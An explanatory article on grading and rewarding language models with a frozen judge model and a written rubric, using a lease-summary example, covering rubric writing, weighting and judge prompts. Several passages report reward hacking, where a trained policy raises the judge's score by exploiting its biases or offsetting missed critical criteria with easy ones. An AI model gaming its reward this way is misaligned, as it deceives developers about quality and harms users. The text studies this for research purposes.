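# Grading and rewarding with a frozen language model and a written rubric

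## What it means to grade with a frozen language model

Grading with a frozen language model means using one language model to score another model's output. The grading model reads the output, compares it with a written list of criteria, and returns verdicts or a number. Developers use these scores to compare models and as rewards in training. They instruct the grading model in ordinary language. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) do not change.

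Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarise a twelve-page lease. A second model then receives the lease, the summary and five criteria:

1. The summary gives the monthly rent and the day it falls due.
2. It gives the size of the deposit and the conditions under which the landlord may keep part of it.
3. It says how much notice the tenant must give before moving out.
4. It mentions the clause that allows a rent increase during the term.
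5. It contains no obligation that is absent from the lease.

The second model marks criteria 1, 2, 4 and 5 as met and criterion 3 as not met. If all five count equally, the summary scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

The model that grades is the judge; papers also call it a verifier, a grader or an autorater. The list is the rubric, and each line of it is a criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement. It says a rubric for language models should state its criteria explicitly, organise them, split them into independent units and make each one checkable on its own. The lease rubric is specific to one prompt. A general rubric ("the summary is accurate", "the summary is concise") would serve for any document but would not mention the notice period.

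*RubricArmor* (2026) gives the plainest version of the arithmetic. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and a rubric with $m$ criteria, the judge returns the verdicts $v_1$ to $v_m$, each of them 1 (met) or 0 (not met), and the score is the fraction met:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \cdots + v_m}{m}$$

Many rubrics also weight their criteria, so that omitting the deposit lowers the score more than omitting the due date. A judge can instead skip the separate verdicts and give the summary a single holistic score, such as 7 out of 10. Chen and colleagues regard holistic grading as a precursor of rubric grading.

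A judge is frozen if nobody updates its weights for the grading task or during the training it supplies rewards for. It is zero-shot if it is given only instructions and criteria, with no graded examples in its training or its prompt. Pasting three lease summaries with their correct marks into the prompt would make the judge few-shot, but it would still be frozen.

### From a score to a reward

So far the score is only a measurement. If the developer now trains the summarising model to score higher, that model is called the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for the system that chooses what to do. For a language model, that means choosing the next word.

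In reinforcement learning, the policy repeatedly writes several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. The judge, or some other source of reward, scores each answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Suppose four summaries of the lease score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares each score with the group's average of 0.6. It raises the probability of the best summary and lowers that of the worst, while the two average ones contribute almost nothing to the update. Many developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, explain that this helps keep the policy from producing unnatural text that happens to earn a high reward.

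The score is the algorithm's only information about how good a summary is, but the tenant wants a summary that is correct and omits nothing that will cost money later. Researchers call the score a proxy reward because it stands in for that quality.

A single wrong verdict can make the judge's score differ from the correct one. Suppose the summary states the deposit but omits when the landlord may keep it. Criterion 2 requires both, so the correct score is 0.6, and a judge that marks the criterion as met gives false credit. If the judge makes this mistake regularly, a policy that omits the conditions gets the same reward as one that explains them, and training doesn't push the policy to include them. To find such errors, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, regrade the same answers with a reference panel of three stronger judges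 from different model families, which they use only for evaluation. They treat the panel as more accurate than the training judge but do not call it ground truth.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for, or while lowering it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score $J$ on an answer $y$, given a prompt $x$ and a rubric $\mathcal{R}$, as a sum:

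$$J(x,y,\mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the developer wants, $B$ collects the judge's biases, such as favoring long or self-congratulatory answers, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Hacking occurs when training raises $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$. Adding the terms is surely a simplification, since the judge's bias toward long answers may depend on what those answers contain. But it shows why a rising score is weak evidence of improvement, because $J$ rises in the same way whichever term is responsible.

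### What the method replaces

Before prompted judges, developers had two main sources of reward for language models. One was a trained reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt together with a record of which answer people preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard way of fitting it, which rests on a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ is

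$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r$ is the number the reward model outputs. If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of 1 point makes it about 73%, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ until the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which is small when the preferred answer is well ahead.

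The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how reliably people prefer one answer to the other. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would leave each prediction unchanged, so a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself. By contrast, a score of 0.8 on the lease rubric comes with the information that the notice period is missing.

The pairs also record choices without reasons. A reward model may learn that people preferred one lease summary, but the labels don't record that the notice period was the reason. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) note in *Constitutional AI* that this kind of training typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. Changing what the model rewards means gathering new labels, whereas a rubric can be changed by editing a sentence. But preference pairs can capture a quality that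 people respond to even if no one thought to put it in a rubric.

The other source is an exact checker, a program that tests whether an answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such checks. The policy receives a fixed reward if a deterministic function confirms its answer and nothing otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model of that name, the model has to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, for instance inside a box, so that a program can find it and compare it with the known result. For programming problems, the developers checked answers with a compiler and a prepared suite of test cases. They did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had found such models open to reward hacking in large-scale training.

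Exact checkers only work on answers that can be tested mechanically. For example, DeepSeek's last training stage brought back model-based preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. Similarly, a script can look for the correct rent in the lease summary, but it cannot tell whether a paraphrase of the deposit clause would mislead a tenant.

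A judge with a rubric can grade some work that an exact checker cannot. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, observe that an exact checker is formally a rubric with one criterion and a mechanical verdict. A rubric with more criteria can combine items that a script could check with items that need a reader. In an example from *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta for following complicated instructions, a user wants hiking recommendations in the Ozarks. The expert-written rubric includes, among other things, whether each duration has the form "Xhrs Xmins" and whether one to three brief paragraphs describe each hike. Pattern matching can check the duration's format, but deciding whether a paragraph describes the hike takes some understanding of the text. People can read every criterion and still disagree with the verdict, because rubric rewards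 are, according to *Autorubric* (2026), interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

### Where the method came from

Bai and colleagues supplied the written principles in December 2022. They wrote roughly ten, in plain language, to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They gave a model a harmful request, two answers to it and one of the principles, and the model chose the better answer in a multiple-choice format. They then trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness. The preference model supplied the reward, so the prompted model did not reward the policy directly. Some of the prompts contained worked examples, so the set-up was not strictly zero-shot.

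A few months later, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used a prompted model to give the reward directly. They trained agents to play simple games and to negotiate. The user described the desired behaviour once, before training. After each round, GPT-3 judged from an account of what had happened whether it fitted the description, and a small program converted the answer into a reward of 0 or 1. A description was enough for familiar ideas such as an equal split between players, but the researchers supplied examples to convey a player's private threshold for rejecting an unfair offer. The outcomes of these games are far easier to assess than a page of prose. Lee and colleagues later applied the idea to written text, using a prompted model's rating from 1 to 10 as the reward.

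The name "judge" spread through chatbot evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (June 2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked strong models to assess answers to open-ended questions. The judge could compare two answers, score one alone, or grade with a reference solution. GPT-4, used mostly with a zero-shot prompt, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. These results showed how well a judge could measure human preferences, but not what would happen once a policy trained against such a judge and began producing answers that suited it.

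Gunjal and colleagues combined these ideas in 2025 by giving each training prompt its own rubric and using the judge's score as the reward. Their recipe remains a standard starting point. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, October 2026) reused Gunjal and colleagues' medical and scientific training sets and varied only the judge, across five models. The resulting policies' test scores differed substantially. The reward therefore depends on the judge as well as the rubric, and training with two different frozen judges can produce different summarisers even when both judges use the same five lease criteria.

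### A frozen judge may still have had training

A judge is "frozen" if its weights don't change during grading or during the policy's training, even if it was fine-tuned earlier. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 responses, each with written feedback and a score from GPT-4, covering a thousand different rubrics. A user can then give the model a new rubric, with no examples, and get a grade. Its weights are fixed at that point and its prompt looks zero-shot, but the model has already been trained extensively to grade. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, lists prompted and fine-tuned judges as separate categories.

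He and colleagues measured how much such preparation can matter. They had experts go through model answers criterion by criterion and record whether each criterion was met, with reasons. They then trained Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model from Meta, first to imitate these assessments and then, by reinforcement learning, to agree with the experts' verdicts. They measured agreement with the experts by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.515 with prompting alone, 0.656 after imitation and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. The trained judge then supplied rewards for a separate policy. It was frozen during that run, but it had already been prepared on roughly 19,000 prompts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 0.723 on the same test with prompting alone, so a stronger general model can make up for the lack of specialised training.

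An "untrained" judge is one that has not been trained to grade, but it may still have learned a good deal from human raters. Lee and colleagues define an off-the-shelf model as one with general pre-training or instruction tuning but no fine-tuning for the specific task. That general training often includes large amounts of human preference data, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this is one reason chat models make plausible judges.

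Users also can't always be sure that a judge is frozen. Kim and colleagues list uncontrolled version changes among the drawbacks of commercial models, and Lee and colleagues warn that the models they used through Google's cloud service may change. The provider of such a service can update the weights even if the developer only sends prompts. The lease summary that scored 0.8 in March might then score 0.6 in June under the same rubric.

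Finally, expert knowledge can enter through the rubric. If a housing lawyer writes the five lease criteria, the lawyer's knowledge of what catches tenants out shapes every score, even though the judge has never seen a graded summary. Expert knowledge enters less directly in the rubrics of Gunjal et al., which a language model wrote from reference answers that stood in for expert supervision. He et al. trained a rubric-writing model on thousands of expert rubrics and also trained the judge on expert verdicts. The term "zero-shot" describes how a judge learned to grade, so readers have to check separately where a study's criteria came from.

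## Writing the rubric

The judge can only reward what the rubric describes. Writing the rubric means deciding whether the criteria should be general or prompt-specific, who or what drafts them, how many to include, how much each counts, and which faults should lower the score.

### General or prompt-specific criteria

A general rubric saves work because one list serves every prompt, but the judge has to interpret its criteria for each prompt. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A judge can apply "include all relevant clinical facts" only if it can identify those facts, whereas a criterion about the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg specifies what to look for.

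*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared broad and conversation-specific criteria on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. It tested whether several Qwen judges preferred a physician's answer to a bad one. The judges used no rubric, five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, criteria from a pool of 37 that many conversations share, or the physicians' criteria for that one conversation. The conversation-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy. The judges often marked the broad ones as met by both answers, which produced ties. But the test probably favors specific criteria. Dhole produced the bad answers by having a model follow rubrics for unrelated questions, so they were bound to miss what the particular patient needed.

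### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the most trusted source of criteria and the most expensive. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, or about ten per conversation. Projects differ on whether experts should see model answers before writing criteria. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) have rubric writers first read several model answers and restate what the user wants. (They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-made data.) In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept candidate answers away from their annotators so that nobody would fit the criteria to features of a particular answer. Reading answers shows an expert which mistakes models make, but the resulting rubric may catch only those mistakes.

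A language model can write the rubric instead, and the result depends heavily on what the model is given. Gunjal and colleagues gave it a reference answer, and also trained policies on rubrics written without one. The pipeline in *ARES* (2026) generates the question, reference answer and rubric together from one source document.

The model may also turn flaws it finds in answers into criteria, and some methods build a whole checklist from candidate answers this way. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write deliberately bad answers that the current rubric might accept. A separate model sees only the task and one of these answers and lists the answer's defects. A further step turns the relevant defects into new criteria. In the lease example, a fluent summary that invents a ban on pets would lead to a criterion about unsupported claims.

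The cheapest arrangement gives the model nothing but the prompt. It has also done worst in most tests, as the measurements below show.

### Three tests of a criterion

A good criterion checks one thing, can be judged from the answer alone, and follows from the task.

A criterion that combines two facts is hard to score when a summary gives only one of them. Suppose a draft of the lease rubric awards 10 points for "states the rent and the notice period", and a summary gives only the rent. A strict judge awards nothing, the same as for a summary with neither fact, while a lenient judge awards all 10. If the writer splits the criterion into "states the monthly rent" and "states the notice period", worth 5 points each, both judges should award 5, and the verdicts show which fact is missing. The lease rubric in the introduction had the same fault, because one criterion combined the size of the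 deposit with the conditions for keeping it.

Compound criteria can look better than they are. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways and recomputed a set of quality measures. Merging criteria raised their average relevance to the task, because a merged criterion covers more of it. A developer who selects rubrics by average relevance will therefore tend to choose ones with compound criteria.

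Criteria can also be split too finely. Mehta and colleagues aim for the smallest unit that still means something, because smaller fragments can give points to confidently wrong answers. If "states that the notice period is two months" were split into "mentions a notice period" and "gives the figure as two months", a summary that told the tenant one month would still get half the points.

If the judge sees only the answer, each criterion must contain the facts needed to check it. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tell their rubric-writing model that "mentions the capital city of Canada" is a bad criterion and that naming Ottawa makes it a good one. Likewise, "states the monthly rent" is short for "states that the monthly rent is £950", which lets the judge check the figure without searching the twelve-page lease.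 But nobody can list every false claim a summary might make, so a judge checking for invented obligations needs to see the lease. Tkachenko and colleagues give their judge only the answer and one criterion, which would not work for this check.

The judge also has to interpret the wording as the writer meant it. Mehta and colleagues describe a criterion that required a poem to avoid alliteration, which failed when the judge flagged the words "his heart". The writer fixed it by defining poetic alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. In their routine check, the writer grades an answer by hand and compares that grade with the judge's verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and confirms that the judge's verdict changes too.

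Whether a criterion follows from the task is harder to decide, because tasks imply more than they state. A lease summary should say who pays for repairs even if the tenant didn't ask, but the rubric should include a word limit only if the tenant asked for one. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a plausible generated rubric that got this wrong. A user wanted Java code that would convert SQL database queries to the Mongo format in all cases, which is not feasible. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit this and define a workable subset. The generated rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't requested. Using the generated rubric, the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case.

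Criteria should also allow different correct answers. According to the instructions in *ARES*, a criterion should describe a fact or a reasoning step, and should require particular words only if the task is about wording. For example, "Rent: £950 monthly" and "you pay £950 each month" should both pass.

### How many criteria

The number of criteria in a rubric varies widely. Zhang and colleagues allowed 2 to 10 per prompt, and most of their rubrics had 4 to 6. Mehta and colleagues used 10 to 40, with a median of 19, for prompts with many constraints.

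Shen and colleagues give a formula that helps explain why more is not always better. Suppose a judge compares two answers by adding up the verdicts of $m$ equally weighted criteria. Each criterion favours the better answer by an average margin $\mu$, its errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. Then the chance of choosing the worse answer satisfies

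$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction acts as the number of independent criteria. If the errors are uncorrelated, it equals $m$, and each added criterion helps as much as the one before. With a correlation of 0.2, five criteria count as 2.8 independent ones, twenty count as 4.2, and no number of criteria can count as more than five. The formula also assumes that every criterion favours the better answer at least slightly, because one that favours the worse answer does harm however long the list is.

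Experiments disagree on how many criteria a rubric should have. In *ARCO* (2026), which grades each step of a question-answering agent, accuracy peaked at three criteria per step. Lists of nine still covered only about three distinct themes, and the rest were mostly duplicates. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on judging generated images and other media, reports that accuracy rose by 0.4 points when the rubric grew from one criterion to five, by another 1.9 at ten and by another 2.3 at twenty. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best size depended on the task. Policies trained with 40 to 50 constraints per rubric scored highest on two of three search benchmarks, while those trained with 5 to 8 did best on all three tests of expert reasoning. But scores did not change steadily with rubric size. On one search benchmark, policies trained with the smallest rubrics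 scored 70.2, those with medium ones 62.2 and those with the largest 71.9.

The quality of the criteria seems to matter more than any of this. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash random subsets of their human-written criteria and found that its accuracy rose from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. When they sampled more machine-written rubrics, accuracy stayed at about 57%. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend the fewest criteria that separate good answers from bad ones and cover the likely faults. They leave out any criterion that every current model would pass or that a judge cannot grade reliably.

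### Weights and penalties

Most rubric writers weight criteria by importance. Tkachenko and colleagues label each criterion critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1 respectively. The physicians' criteria that Dhole reproduces can each add or subtract up to 10 points.

In the rest of the lease example, the tenant has asked for a summary of under 150 words. The rubric is the following, which leaves out the deposit and the rent increase to keep the arithmetic short.

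| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the monthly rent | 5 |
| States the notice period | 5 |
| Says who pays for repairs | 3 |
| Contains a claim not in the lease | −5 |
| Is under 150 words | 2 |

A perfect summary earns 15 points. A summary whose only error is omitting the notice period earns 10, and so does one whose only error is inventing a ban on pets. The weights therefore penalize the two errors equally, but a housing lawyer might well consider one worse than the other.

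Experts' weights can be poor even when their criteria are sound. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's view of which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, less essential criteria tended to carry more points. The panel consisted of five expert profiles played by GPT-5.5, so the result shows that the experts disagreed with a model and does not prove that they were wrong. On average, an answer could fail the lowest-weighted criterion that the panel called essential, meet every other requirement, and keep 95% of the score. This figure depends less on the panel's fine distinctions.

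This happens because a weighted sum lets points from one criterion make up for another. A summary earns 5 points for being short and explaining repairs, as many as the notice period is worth, but neither quality helps a tenant who gives notice too late. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a weakness that policies learn to use, meeting easy criteria to offset a missed critical one. Raising the weight of the notice period reduces the problem but does not remove it.

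Penalties are better suited to faults an answer commits, such as inventing a clause, than to omissions. Without a penalty for invention, a policy could add false obligations and lose no points. *ARES* requires every rubric to contain both positive and negative criteria. Shen and colleagues use only positive weights, on the grounds that a writer can always turn a penalty into a reward for avoiding the fault. They are right when the scores are used to rank answers, because replacing the lease penalty with 5 points for containing no unsupported claim would add exactly 5 to every summary's total. But the absolute scores would change, and a blank page would earn 7 points out of 20 instead of 2 out of 15.

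Negative weights also make it easy to deduct points for good behaviour by mistake. One machine-written criterion that Dhole reproduces, for a case of a woman in labour at a rural health post, reads "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" and carries −5 points. A judge that follows it literally deducts points from a safe answer. Such errors may help explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. The lease rubric avoids this problem by describing the fault, so "met" means the summary has invented something.

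A penalty can also duplicate a reward. If the lease rubric added "fails to state the notice period" at −5, that one omission would lower the score by 10 points. *RubricArmor* checks revised rubrics for criteria that reward or punish the same property twice.

### How good are machine-written rubrics?

Dhole measured how closely rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, matched those written by HealthBench's physicians. Given only the conversation, the model wrote rubrics that were broadly sensible but generic. About 56% of the criteria in each set had no close counterpart in the other. These rates depend heavily on what counts as close. With a looser threshold, only 9% of the model's criteria lacked a counterpart.

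Dhole's method, RubricRAG, searches earlier conversations for similar ones and puts their physician-written rubrics into the model's prompt as examples. Both mismatch rates fell to about 41%, though near-duplicate criteria became more common. Dhole also scored a set of physicians' answers with each generated rubric and correlated these scores with those from the human rubrics. The correlation was 0.43 for rubrics written from the prompt alone, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.55 with retrieved ones. Fine-tuning the model on physicians' rubrics reached only 0.46. Retrieval is therefore an easy improvement for a developer who already has expert rubrics for similar prompts.

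Zhang and colleagues isolated the rubric's effect on the judge's choices. In March 2026 they published 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference and a human-written rubric for each prompt. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, or with the human one. The percentages of correct choices for four of the seven judges were:

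| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across all seven, the human rubric beat the judge's own by 22 to 28 points. Stronger judges did not reliably narrow the gap, so deciding what to check was harder than checking it. Some judges scored below 50%, worse than guessing, because the researchers had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Almost any explicit list of criteria may help on such pairs, so the modest gains from self-written rubrics are less impressive than they look.

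Rubrics written from the prompt alone made results worse in tests by Shen and colleagues, who published their remedy, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), in February 2026. RRD first shows a model the prompt and eight sample answers and asks it for criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into two finer ones, on the reasoning that a criterion most answers meet does little to distinguish them. One filter then discards criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and another removes duplicates. The cycle stops once the filters have rejected a set number of proposed criteria, 15 in the main experiments. A final step can set the weights so that groups of correlated criteria don't dominate the total score.

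In a test on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and judged. Its accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and fell to 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone. Accuracy rose to 66.8% when it saw sample answers while writing the rubrics, and the full method reached 73.3%. So most of the improvement over judging without a rubric came from the sample answers, before any splitting or filtering. With equal weights the method scored 70.0%, which suggests that the choice of weights matters less than that of criteria.

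Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the sample answers. Half came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all of them came from GPT-4o, accuracy dropped to 62.3%. JudgeBench's problems cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so Gemini's answers may have supplied correct solutions as well as better ideas about quality. With Llama 3.1-405B as both writer and judge, adding a rubric raised accuracy by less, from 57.4% to 64.8%.

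Recursive splitting can also produce a rubric that no longer fits the task. In one of the study's examples, a user wanted a sales email that was as short as possible. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final rubric had thirty, including requirements for a relatable analogy, industry case studies, specific dollar amounts and an outline of the service's steps. A vague criterion about concise language had replaced the word limit, and an email that met all thirty criteria could hardly have been short.

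Tkachenko and colleagues built on this approach in October 2026. Their pipeline drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a stronger model's answers from a weaker one's. For each criterion $c$ they compute

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the stronger model} - \text{pass rate of the weaker model}$$

and, after adding criteria for whatever the draft overlooked, they delete any with a value below −0.10. In their own tests on five benchmarks, the resulting scores agreed with expert rubrics 9% better than those of the best competing method, with RRD among the competitors. Comparing models in this way has a weakness that Shen and colleagues acknowledge for their own filter: people may prefer caution or brevity where the stronger model doesn't supply it. If stronger models wrote longer lease summaries, the filter could delete "is under 150 words", even though the tenant asked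 for it.

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether a model should write a new rubric for every prompt. Qwen3-8B chose the best answer on RewardBench 2 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% with one it had written. With a rubric, the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash went only from 68.3% to 68.7% on RewardBench 2 and lost 1.7 points on the older RewardBench. The researchers had a model classify a sample of Qwen's failures. The most common causes were missing criteria (34%) and criteria misaligned with the task or too rigid (24%). The researchers attribute the problem mainly to writing the rubric without seeing the candidate answers, which meant the model could not predict where they would differ. Telling the judge to treat the rubric as only an AI-generated reference did not solve the problem.

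Generated rubrics did especially badly on safety prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on these prompts fell from 68.0% to 60.9% when it used its own rubrics. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash scored 25% on safety with rubrics generated by one method, compared with 91% with human rubrics, which stated when the model should refuse. A rubric that lists what a complete answer contains will score an answer that complies with a harmful request above a refusal.

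As an alternative, Yue and colleagues wrote one set of instructions per domain, covering how to compare answers as well as what to look for, and reused it for every prompt. Qwen3-8B reached 70.5% this way and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86.8%. General guidance thus beat prompt-specific rubrics, the reverse of Dhole's result. But physicians wrote Dhole's prompt-specific criteria, whereas here a model wrote them from the prompt alone. The comparison between general instructions and generated rubrics also isn't entirely even, because the method develops its instructions from 100 examples per domain with known correct choices, and the model wrote its rubrics without them.

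Newer models have not removed the difficulty. In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues had three models, including Anthropic's Opus-5, write rubrics for 105 HealthBench prompts. They then asked GPT-5.6-Terra to edit its own answers as little as possible to meet every generated criterion. If the rubrics captured what physicians want, the edited answers should also have met more of the physicians' criteria. Editing to satisfy Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics produced no such improvement, and editing to satisfy Opus-5's produced a small one. But when GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail the generated criteria, the answers also failed many of the physicians' criteria. A developer could therefore use such a rubric to notice that a model's answers are getting worse, but would have much less reason to expect that training a model to satisfy it would improve them.

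## Prompting the judge and computing the score

The judge receives the rubric as part of a longer prompt, and a program turns the judge's reply into a number. Developers make choices at both steps that can change an answer's score even when the rubric stays the same.

### The parts of a grading prompt

A typical grading prompt has six parts. For the lease summary they might read:

| Part | Wording |
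|---|---|
| Role | You are an experienced housing adviser. |
| Task | Check the summary against each numbered criterion. |
| Material | The tenant's request, the full lease and the summary |
| Criteria | 1. States that the monthly rent is £950. 2. States that the notice period is two months. (And so on.) |
| Partial satisfaction | Mark a criterion as met only if the summary satisfies every part of it. |
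| Output format | For each criterion, write one sentence of explanation, then true or false. |

Mahmoud and colleagues print the full template they gave to both the training judge and the reference panel. The template describes the model as an expert evaluator and instructs it to grade every criterion in a single call. For each criterion, the model returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

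Much of the template deals with borderline cases. If a criterion has several parts, the verdict is true only if the answer satisfies all of them. But if the criterion lists examples after "such as", "for example" or "including", one of them is enough. An answer that mentions only LED bulbs meets a criterion about practical ways to save electricity, even though the criterion also lists thermostat settings and unplugging idle devices. Rubric writers need to know this rule, because a summary that covers insurance but never mentions repairs would meet the criterion "explains the tenant's duties, including repairs and insurance".

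For a negative criterion, the judge returns true if the answer has the fault and false if it doesn't. For example, a concise answer should get false for "is overly verbose". The scoring program applies the negative sign, so if the judge used "true" to mean approval, the program would deduct points from answers that avoided the fault.

The template includes four worked examples, so a judge using it is not strictly zero-shot. The examples are graded one-line answers about electricity, the seasons and photosynthesis. They show the judge how to format and interpret its verdicts, but give it little information about what a good medical answer contains.

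The explanation comes before the verdict in these examples. Language models write from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. The explanation also gives the developer something to inspect when a verdict looks wrong. *Autorubric*, a grading framework that requires explanations, warns that they are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

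### One answer or two

A judge can grade one answer at a time or compare two. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both methods, without a rubric, on pairs of answers with a known human preference. On RewardBench, GPT-4o identified the preferred answer 88.0% of the time when it scored the two answers separately from 1 to 9, and 90.5% when it compared them directly. Smaller models often did better with separate scores. For example, Prometheus-2-7B identified the preferred answer in 81.6% of the MT-Bench pairs when it scored answers separately. When it compared them directly, it reached 75.4% if it wrote an explanation first and 33.4% if it didn't.

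Comparisons require many more judge calls in training. GRPO needs a reward for every answer in a group, so a group of $G$ answers takes $G$ calls if the judge grades them one at a time. Comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution because the order can sway its choice. With both orders, a group of eight takes 56 calls instead of 8. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train with groups of eight and rely mainly on single-answer scores, citing the number of calls that comparisons require. A developer could save calls by comparing each answer only with one fixed reference answer.

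A comparison also doesn't measure how good either answer is. If two lease summaries both omit the notice period, one still wins. Mahmoud and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their rubric-free evaluation. Their judges see two answers together but rate each from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and then give each an overall rating.

### One call per criterion or one for all

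*Autorubric* sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call to prevent halo effects, in which a good result on one criterion inflates the scores on others. For example, a summary that explains the rent clearly might get too high a score on the notice period. But with 16 summaries per prompt and five criteria, this takes 80 requests instead of 16.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared grading one criterion per request with grading the whole rubric at once, using three low-priced judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The data included human judgments for 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine sets, among them chemistry exam answers, medical conversations and learners' essays. Grading the whole rubric at once reduced the number of requests to 1,021 and lowered the cost by 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek.

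Costs fell less than the number of requests because most of the money went on the text the judges wrote, and they had to write a verdict and an explanation for each criterion either way. Caching also made separate calls cheaper, because providers discount an opening that many requests share. The discount covered about 80% of Luna's input in those calls. But the researchers put the criterion before the answer, so the discount covered little beyond the fixed instructions, and they paid for the answer's text again with every criterion. Putting the long material first and the criterion last should extend the discount to that material, which would matter for a twelve-page lease.

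Accuracy mostly stayed the same when judges saw the whole rubric instead of one criterion at a time. Of the 27 combinations of a judge and a set, 16 showed no difference larger than 5 points, seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear change. With the whole rubric, Luna and Gemini each gained about 6 points on learners' essays, but Luna lost 5.3 points on long answers to questions and Gemini lost 4.5 on assistant replies. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a small effect. Their judges' agreement with medical experts shifted by less than 1.5 points when the judges graded each criterion in isolation.

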